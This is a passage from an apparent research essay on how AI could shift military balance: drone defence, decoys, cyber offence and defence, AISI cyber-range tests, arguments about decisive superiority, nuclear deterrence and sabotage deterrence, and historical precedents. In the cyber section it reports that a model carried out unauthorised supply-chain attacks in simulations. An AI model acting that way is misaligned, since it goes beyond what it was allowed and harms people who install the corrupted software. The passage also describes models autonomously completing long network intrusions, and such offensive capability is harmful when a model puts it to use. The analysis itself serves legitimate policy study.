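The attacker does best in the middle, when it has enough drones to use the gaps and the defender has too few batteries to close them. The last row depends on the assumption that no number of drones can overwhelm a battery. If 200 drones converging on one depot exhaust the battery's ammunition, the defender must close the gaps and also be able to move interceptors or mass them faster than the attacker masses drones.

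Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may meet the conditions for this pattern but that missile defence probably does not. A defence that stops 90% of missiles lets through 10 of 100, or 100 of 1,000, so the damage grows even if the defence expands in step with the attack. If the missiles are nuclear, even 10 would be catastrophic. A small drone does far less harm, so a defence that lets a few through can still succeed.

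Several writers doubt that today's drones favour attackers. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, in *Security Studies*, draws on radar engineering and signal processing to challenge the consensus that drones can defeat modern air defences. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could help Taiwan resist an invasion by raising Chinese losses and complicating supply, if Taiwan can buy them cheaply and keep producing them. *Swords and Shields* argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on which uses of autonomy turn out to matter most, since some weapons, such as missiles that hunt radars, exist mainly to breach defences.

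### Hiding against finding

A large force helps little if the enemy can see and hit all of it. AI makes forces easier to find by combining satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. The RAND team still expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI also helps forces hide.

ScienceBlog describes "fog of war machines", the report's term for programs that would coordinate physical and electronic decoys, time movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic and deliberately reveal some real units. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on a few gifted amateurs, but software could make deception a routine part of every operation.

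Decoys work by lowering the base rate of real targets. Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys, and the enemy's software recognises 90% of real launchers but mistakes 10% of decoys for launchers. It flags nine real launchers and nine decoys, so half the enemy's strikes hit real launchers. If the army puts out 990 decoys instead, the software flags nine real launchers and 99 decoys, and only one strike in 12 hits a real launcher. The enemy would have to cut the software's error rate on decoys more than tenfold for half its strikes to hit real launchers again.

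This advantage lasts only while decoys fool every sensor the enemy uses. An inflatable launcher may look right from above but give off no heat or radio signals. If the enemy checks each flagged object with an independent sensor of the same quality, about eight real launchers and ten decoys remain on the list. The hider then needs better decoys, which cost more. Airfields, ports and bridges can't move, so deception protects them less.

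The RAND team also argues mathematically that more computing power can't guarantee that data from many sensors will be combined into one picture in time. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds the exact answer quickly in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the result concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and an officer usually needs only a good guess. The team argues more persuasively that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

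### Central command against local command

The RAND team expects mission command to survive because missing information also limits how far AI can change command. It expects neither extreme centralisation, with one system directing every unit, nor extreme decentralisation, with swarms deciding for themselves, although AI could support either. In its view, the main constraint on command is who knows what, rather than how fast anyone can think. For example, a forward unit sees a blocked road that headquarters can't see, while headquarters knows about reserves that the unit doesn't. AI helps both use their information better, but each still has a different part of it.

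The case for local decisions is weaker when communications are fast and reliable, and jamming strengthens it. If headquarters can plan in a second but receives positions three minutes late, an enemy vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour is already two kilometres from where the plan puts it. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* reaches a similar view by considering vulnerability. It argues that the large American staff, which follows a design some 200 years old, is too slow and an easy target for Chinese cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. It recommends smaller staffs that use AI.

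Under mission command, either people or machines can make the local decisions, because a commander can give aims and limits to a company of soldiers or to a swarm.

### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Hackers usually have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. The RAND team thinks AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about scaling is another reason to expect the advantage to shrink in the long run.

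Suppose that a program has 100 flaws. AI lets the attacker and the defender each search harder, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The defender repairs what it finds. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender has missed is

$$100\,p(1-p).$$

Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides search so little that *p* is 1%, the attacker has about one usable flaw. The number rises to 25 when *p* is 50% and falls back to about one at 99%. At 99.9%, the attacker has 0.1 usable flaws on average, so it usually has none.

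Military systems may take a long time to reach this long-run outcome. The calculation assumes that defenders install repairs before attackers strike and that updates bring no new flaws, but a warship's control software may go years without an update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in organisations that lag behind the best-protected firms, because many run custom software that big technology companies do not repair for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage against critical infrastructure because they need only one overlooked flaw. The RAND team also warns that if an AI program guards a network, an enemy who takes over that program has access to everything it guards.

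These arguments can all be right about different systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that a single verdict on the balance is useful, since the term can refer to how often attacks occur, how much damage they do or how hard they are to carry out. Military advantage depends most on whether an attacker can disable a particular system when a war begins.

### What AI hackers could do in 2026

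The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. Its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above that trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their limits well.

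The institute also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is an attack on an industrial control system, with seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

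| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed at it. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed either six times or three. But the attempts do show that some models can sometimes finish a long intrusion without help.

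A defended military network would be harder to attack than the institute's networks, which are small and undefended. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody monitors the simulated network and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real attack, the risk of detection would add up over many steps. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, the attacker would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that succeeds in six of ten undefended runs would then succeed unnoticed in about one of nine, assuming that detection and failure are independent.

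Defenders can also slow an attack down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race between detecting an intruder and getting past each layer of defence, and finds that small changes in their relative speed greatly affect the risk of a breach. Defenders can require human approval for risky actions or lock accounts, and attackers often move slowly to avoid notice. An AI that could finish an attack in an hour may therefore have to take weeks. A military attack must also work at a particular hour, and a failed attempt may reveal the method.

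The ranges may also understate what AI can do. The institute found that models still improve when it lets them run for longer, and a state could combine them with human experts, stolen passwords and spies. Newer models have also come out since May. But a commander would hesitate to use a cyberweapon that might escape control and spread to an ally's networks. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people install, more often than the company's earlier models did.

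### From better AI to stronger forces

A lead in AI research gives a military advantage only if rivals can't get similar results with weaker models, and for guidance and target recognition they often can. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Limits on the sale of the most advanced chips would do little to stop either kind of work.

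Long cyberattacks depend more on having a strong model, but the lead it gives may still be short. On "The Last Ones", AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, did worse than a model seven months older. A lead of several months could be decisive in an attack planned in advance, but it is less useful in a war that lasts years.

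*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) argues that armies should prioritise good data and getting a good enough model into use over having the most advanced model. It cites the "Tizzy angle", a rule of thumb that British controllers used in the Second World War to steer fighters towards German bombers. The rule raised the interception rate to about 90% when controllers knew the bombers' altitude. It was simple, but Britain had the radar, communications and trained staff to apply it.

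The RAND team likewise expects the advantage to go to the side that reorganises best, which may not be the side with the best algorithms. The need to reorganise is a particular obstacle to the strategy of mass. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI to spread more slowly in physical autonomous systems than in intelligence analysis and decision support. An air force can install a better planning program on its existing computers, but it can't field 950 robotic fighters until a factory has built them, and they lose their price advantage if officials keep adding expensive features.

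## Arguments that advanced AI could give one state decisive superiority

Slow manufacturing, procurement and reorganisation limit what an armed force gains from better software. People who expect AI to give one state decisive superiority think that much more capable AI would overcome these limits. In their argument, a state gains a lead in AI, and its AI systems then take over AI research and widen the lead. The improved systems invent new weapons or run factories that build robots in enormous numbers. The state fields these forces before its rivals catch up and uses them to destroy, block or disable a rival's nuclear weapons, so that the rival can no longer retaliate.

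The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 33%. At 50% per step, the probability is about 3%. However, a very sudden jump in AI capabilities would make all the later steps more likely, and some routes to superiority don't require every step. For example, a state with an overwhelming ability to hack might not need factories.

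### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

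Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated researchers compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. But the coalition had spent decades building its equipment and learning to use it. The war is good evidence of what a lead in fielded equipment can do against a state that, like Iraq, has no nuclear weapons. It provides very little evidence of how quickly a state can build and field that equipment.

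Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND make a more cautious case, which Mitre (2025) presented to the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They think AGI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. One example they give is a program so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that a single cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers.

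Mitre and Predd think wonder weapons are worth planning for but don't predict them. They also describe a slower "systemic shift", in which AGI changes many parts of the military balance and the states that adopt it best gain the advantage. Being first is decisive only in the wonder weapon scenario.

Tom Davidson describes an economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches

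$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

after *t* years, where *k* sets the speed. Suppose that country A starts twice as large as country B and initially grows by 5% a year, so that B grows by 2.5%. A is three times as large as B after ten years, 11 times after 18 years and 21 times after 19. In year 20, the formula gives A an infinite economy, which is impossible. How far A really gets ahead depends on how long growth keeps accelerating before energy, land or materials run short.

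Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. Countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of world output could lose to a bloc of all the others. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and it already has it if its allies count. He is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy inventions instead of making them. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to German factories, and the new robots would then be built and located in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

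### How long a lead lasts

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This lag is only a rough guide to the gap between countries. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the Chinese army can download them. China might have better models that it keeps secret, which would make the true gap smaller, but American companies have unreleased models too.

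Other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's May estimate of four months, the gap would be seven or eight months.

Even eight months is short compared with the decades-long procurement cycles that Goncharuk complained about. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), assumes that armed forces and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. Suppose two states each take five years to turn a design into a fielded force. If one gets the necessary AI four months after the other, it also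 fields its force four months later, and it has years before then to spy on the leader and prepare countermeasures.

A short lead is worth more if production grows very fast. If the stock of military robots doubles every *D* months, a state that is *L* months ahead has

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as many as its rival. With a four-month lead, that is only 26% more if the stock doubles every year, but 16 times as many if it doubles every month. Davidson thinks that doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology. Aschenbrenner suggests economic growth in the tens of percent a year, which is far slower. At 30% a year, a four-month lead is worth about 9% more output, and even a two-year lead is worth only 69%. Growth at that rate would not make a lead of months decisive through numbers alone, so the leader's weapons would have to be much better as well.

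That is why automated AI research matters so much to the argument. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. If progress accelerates, the gap in ability does grow, even if the gap in time stays the same. A rival that follows the same path four months behind stays four months behind, but AI improves more in those four months. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in that time, the leader has a brief but very large advantage. The outcome then depends on whether the leader can do anything decisive before the rival reaches the same point.

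The leader may also lose its lead. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, or even a finished automated researcher. Stealing a model would erase much of the lead in a day, although the thief would still need enough computers to run it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that spying and copying happen at human speed, so if a country's AI makes years of progress in months, stolen secrets may already be out of date when they arrive.

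*Decisive Economic Advantage*, which introduces a RAND report of the same name, notes that earlier technological leads eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The report asks what would have to be different about AGI for a lead to last. Rivals might match the leader's models but not its economy, because they have fewer factories, power stations and chips for putting those models to use.

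### From inventions to armies

Even if an AI invented excellent weapons, its owner would still have a lot to do to gain dominance. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically convert AGI into geopolitical dominance. The AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it would not always do. CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control would also hurt the leading state, and political upheaval might too.

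James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains why turning AGI's ideas into military power is slow. If AGI had a brilliant idea for coordinating drone swarms, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and train an army to use the swarms. They would disagree about many of these choices and withhold information from each other, and a more intelligent adviser could not resolve these disagreements through computation alone.

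Fearon's point is strong as long as people run the factories and the army. It weakens if AI runs them, because AI systems that share a goal and exchange information freely would have fewer disputes to settle. But a government would get this benefit only after handing over much of its economy and armed forces to AI. That would require a great deal of trust, and generals and companies would have reasons to resist.

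A cyber weapon is the most plausible wonder weapon because software largely avoids the delays of building and training an army. Fearon accepts that if one state could break into its enemy's systems while keeping its own secure, it could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least for a while. If both sides can break in, he expects the opposite effect, because neither can be confident that its own equipment will work on the day of an attack.

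Fearon also thinks that a state that uses AGI on the battlefield early might seize disputed territory. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be conventional superiority, perhaps only in one region, whereas a decisive advantage also requires a way to overcome the other side's nuclear deterrent.

### Finding the submarines and the trucks

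A state can try to escape nuclear retaliation by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, stopping them in flight, or cutting the links between leaders and launch crews.

An attacker has to find the weapons before destroying them. Silos stay where they are, so nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines and trucks. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so searchers mainly listen for a submarine's noise. AI might detect a quiet submarine by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Trucks are easier to see, but they move. If a satellite spots a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives half an hour later, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen. The attacker has to follow it until impact, through tunnels and under trees. Aschenbrenner expects improved sensors to make this possible, and imagines millions of mouse-sized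 drones that sneak into the enemy's country and sabotage its weapons.

The attack has to destroy almost every target at once, and the arithmetic is the same as for intercepting every warhead. If the attack destroys each of 100 launchers with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
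|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99%, which would be an extraordinary result against hidden targets, the attacker is more likely than not to face retaliation. A surviving submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

Missile defence improves these odds considerably. Suppose the attack has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defence stops 90% of the missiles. Each launcher then has a 0.5% chance of landing a hit, and there is a 61% chance that none does. An attacker may therefore do better by combining several mediocre methods than by relying on a single excellent one.

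These calculations assume that failures are independent, but many would have a common cause. Suppose that the attack usually has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, but that one time in ten a shared fault, such as a type of decoy that fools every sensor, lowers this to 59%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that no launcher survives rises from 0.6% to about 33%, because the failures are now concentrated in the cases with the shared fault. In those cases, about 41 launchers survive on average. The shared fault also limits the chance of complete success to about 90%, even if the attack works perfectly the other nine times out of ten.

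An attacker also needs to know its chances before it risks its own cities. It would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident of destroying a launcher at least 99.9% of the time. Fearon points out that no state can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. AI could run millions of simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions about an enemy that is hiding its forces and may change its plans.

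### Missile defence and command systems

Missile defence has similar problems. Fearon notes that some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and that an attacker can add decoys much more cheaply than real warheads. A state facing a near-perfect shield could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities or release underwater drones near ports. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which would help against missiles but not against smuggled bombs or underwater drones.

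An attacker targeting command systems would try to keep the order to retaliate from reaching the crews. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that states can defend these systems by air-gapping them, which means physically separating them from outside networks. Some links still have to use radio, and Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and code tables printed on paper. He adds that disabling communications is usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the enemy restored contact. A frightened state could also arrange for its weapons to launch without a fresh order, which would make the state harder to disarm but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

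### The dispute over nuclear deterrence

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the best-known scholars to doubt that nuclear states can count on being able to retaliate. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike, was ending. They repeated the warning in 2023. Their argument predates modern AI and rests largely on more accurate weapons and better sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undo mutually assured destruction.

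Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, write in a *Foreign Affairs* article, quoted in their interview with 80,000 Hours, that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries. However, they think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises the book, Geist argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough for a successful first strike, and that defenders can use decoys to make the task even harder. Rough estimates may be enough in ordinary combat, but an attacker that must destroy every weapon the enemy could retaliate with needs nearly perfect ones.

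Much of the disagreement is about what kind of arsenal the attacker would face. Lieber and Press looked at the forces states actually had, including their weaknesses, while Fearon and Geist consider what a worried state could do to protect itself. A small or carelessly managed arsenal may well be vulnerable, and AI could make it more so. A large state has many options, few of which require advanced AI. It can build more trucks and decoys or, in a suggestion Fearon relays, move its missile submarines into large lakes where enemy submarines cannot follow. These measures take time, so a sudden jump in the attacker's abilities is the most dangerous case. Still, defeating a large, well-hidden arsenal looks like the least likely step in the chain.

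If that step fails, the leading state gets far less than dominance. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore win even if it is weaker. On this view, a country that produced 99% of the world's output still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

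### How the belief in dominance could cause war

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what AGI can actually do. If leaders believe that a rival is about to gain permanent superiority, they may prefer to attack while they still can, even without proof that the rival will become dominant.

A simple calculation separates the possible kinds of attack. Let *p* be the probability that a leader gives to a rival's dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* the loss from being dominated and *C* the cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile if

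$$p\,s\,L > C.$$

Suppose the loss from being dominated, *L*, is 100, and *p* is the leader's estimate of the probability that it will happen. If open war would bring a loss of 40 and has a 50% chance of preventing domination, the leader will choose it only if *p* is above 80%. A covert cyberattack with a loss of 2 and a 10% chance of success looks worthwhile once *p* is above 20%. If open war would bring nuclear retaliation as bad as being dominated, no value of *p* can justify it. The decision depends on the leader's estimate rather than the true probability, so a mistaken belief is just as dangerous as a correct one.

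*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, but the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

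China may also have little reason to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy the results and use them better. Sabotage would damage the research they hoped to steal.

War could also begin through fear of a first strike. If each side suspects that the other can destroy its nuclear weapons, both have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if both are wrong. Fearon considers this more likely than a carefully planned attempt to disarm a rival. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have progressed, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that a faster race would lead companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which becomes harder to achieve the more each side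 believes that being first will be decisive.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, rivals who feared being dominated would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers. If it does, governments might be safer agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack than discovering it in a crisis.

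One weakness in the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on its own estimate of a rival's AI progress, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see. Mueller expects outsiders to find progress towards AGI hard to monitor precisely. A state that sets its threshold for attacking too low may start a war over an ordinary research project, while one that sets it too high may act too late. IAPS thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond to a transition lasting months or years, but might not if there were an unexpected breakthrough.

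Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. A company can keep copies of its models in several places and repair a damaged data centre, so a cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks. Missile strikes would do more damage but could lead to nuclear war. The victim of a covert attack may not know who was responsible, which makes retaliation less likely but also makes such attacks hard to deter. MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, so any measure that protects a laboratory from spies and terrorists makes the threat of sabotage less credible.

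The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026), written for RAND, develops a related approach. In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" an attack if it can survive and still retaliate, so its commanders don't have to fire at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

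Unlike MAIM, AGI Rideout doesn't require a government to judge exactly when a rival has become too dangerous. It also reduces what either side gains by being first. If submarines stay hidden and power grids recover quickly from cyberattacks, a rival's lead of several months is less frightening and gives less reason to attack. The protection is expensive, though, and Mueller warns that a few exposed weak points can make the rest of the spending nearly useless, since an attacker will look for them. Resilience also works best against threats that engineers can anticipate, so it would offer less protection against a wonder weapon that worked in an unforeseen way. But sabotage would stop such a weapon only if the government noticed it before its rival could use it.

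## What past military technologies show about lasting advantage

Several states have held a clear lead in an important military technology. Their experience gives some evidence of how long a lead in AI might last and how useful it might be.

| Technology | Leader | Length of the lead | What the leader achieved | What ended or limited the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | United States | Four years as sole owner, 1945–1949 | Helped force Japan's surrender | A Soviet bomb, built with the help of spies |
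| Aircraft carriers | Britain, then Japan, then the United States | Britain until the 1920s, Japan for about six months, the United States since about 1943 | American control of the Pacific and air power far from home | Submarines and anti-ship missiles limit it |
| Armoured divisions | Germany | About two years, 1939–1941 | Conquest of Poland and France | Soviet size, production and deep defences |
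| Precision weapons and stealth | United States | Roughly 20 years from 1991 | Victories over Iraq and Yugoslavia with few losses | Better radar, Chinese missiles, and insurgents who offered few targets |
| Armed drones | United States | 10 to 15 years from 2001 | Strikes on militants in places with weak air defences | Chinese, Turkish and Iranian drones |

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent for a "wonder weapon" that only one state has. It did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin although he had no bomb, and the United States responded with an airlift. At the end of 1947 the United States had a few dozen bombs at most, too few to be sure of defeating so large a country, and its leaders did not want another world war. American reluctance therefore explains the outcome as much as the weapon's limits do. The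 first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of an American design. The United States kept the larger arsenal for almost 30 more years, but it could no longer attack without risking nuclear retaliation.

The United States has led in aircraft carriers for generations, although Britain pioneered them. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but that year it also gave the Royal Air Force control of naval aircraft, and its carrier aircraft fell behind. Japan sent six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and lost four of them at Midway six months later. American shipyards then completed more than a dozen large carriers before the war ended. Few states have since been able to afford the ships, aircraft, escorts and years of practice, and the Soviet Union mostly invested in ways to sink carriers instead.

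Germany's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940 came closest to decisive superiority over a major power, even though France and its allies had more tanks, and many French tanks had thicker armour and larger guns. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and radios, and sent them through the Ardennes while the best French mobile forces moved into Belgium. A different French deployment might have stopped them. The same methods failed in 1941 against the Soviet Union, which could lose whole armies and still raise new ones.

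In 1991, guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions the American-led coalition dropped on Iraq, but they hit many of the most important targets. The F-117 stealth aircraft could get through Iraqi air defences without help from jamming aircraft. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that better radar has since largely eroded this advantage, and that newer stealth aircraft such as the F-35 carry their own jamming equipment. Yugoslav forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, partly because of poor mission planning.

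### Who can adopt a new technology

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that two requirements determine how far and how fast a military innovation spreads, and through this its effect on international politics. A state needs the money to buy or build the technology, and it needs an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights.

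Expensive innovations tend to favour rich states, while cheap ones that demand a new way of fighting can favour newcomers with few established habits, as in Horowitz's example of suicide bombing by terrorist groups. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation, which is consistent with the long American lead. Nuclear weapons, which nine states now have, mainly require money and technical skill, because a government can add a small nuclear force without reorganising its army.

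On this theory, a lead in AI could be brief for some uses and long for others. Cheap guidance modules for drones should spread quickly, while software that helps run a whole campaign should spread more slowly. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an armed force has to make such software work for the officers who use it and with older equipment and other organisations, including allies that may adopt AI at a different pace.

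Horowitz's theory is weakest in how it measures organisational capacity. Critics writing for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF object that he judges a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, and they propose using its size instead. There is also no agreed measure of how well the American or Chinese army could reorganise around AI, so the theory is better at explaining past adoption than at forecasting who will adopt AI first.

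### Electricity as a precedent

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and think that comparing it with a single weapon is misleading. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after people redesign other things around it. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with one electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the factory.

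Ding and Dafoe expect a technology of this kind to change armed forces through many separate improvements, and to increase arms production by making civilian industry more efficient. Both effects take decades. Engineers had industrial dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Ding and Dafoe attribute the surge in British aircraft production during the First World War to cheap and plentiful electricity. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

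Few people foresaw any of this. Magazine writers around 1900 imagined electric rays that would destroy armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented and promoted many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever." Today's forecasters of autonomous weapons may likewise be focusing on the most dramatic use of AI and missing the most important ones.

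Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, and they test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian army trained scientists, bought electrical equipment and built advanced electric mines, but the country had too few engineers and depended on foreign suppliers. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, which suggests its general backwardness does not fully explain its failure with electricity. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines.

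If AI follows electricity's timetable, counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case is limited evidence and that adoption may be getting faster. They also wrote before large language models came into wide use. Unlike electricity, AI can help with its own adoption, because programmers can use it to rewrite the software that an army has to change.

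Slow adoption can still leave some countries ahead. Ding and Dafoe expect countries with many ordinary AI engineers to have a lasting advantage, even if a rival has a few brilliant researchers. In a 2018 article that they quote, Horowitz raised the possibility that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, unless the most important uses were purely military or needed very expensive computing. Both could be right, since a country can download a model many years before it reorganises its army to use it. Electricity did not make any one state dominant, because Britain, Germany and the United States all electrified within a few decades of each other.

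### Why some weapons are hard to copy

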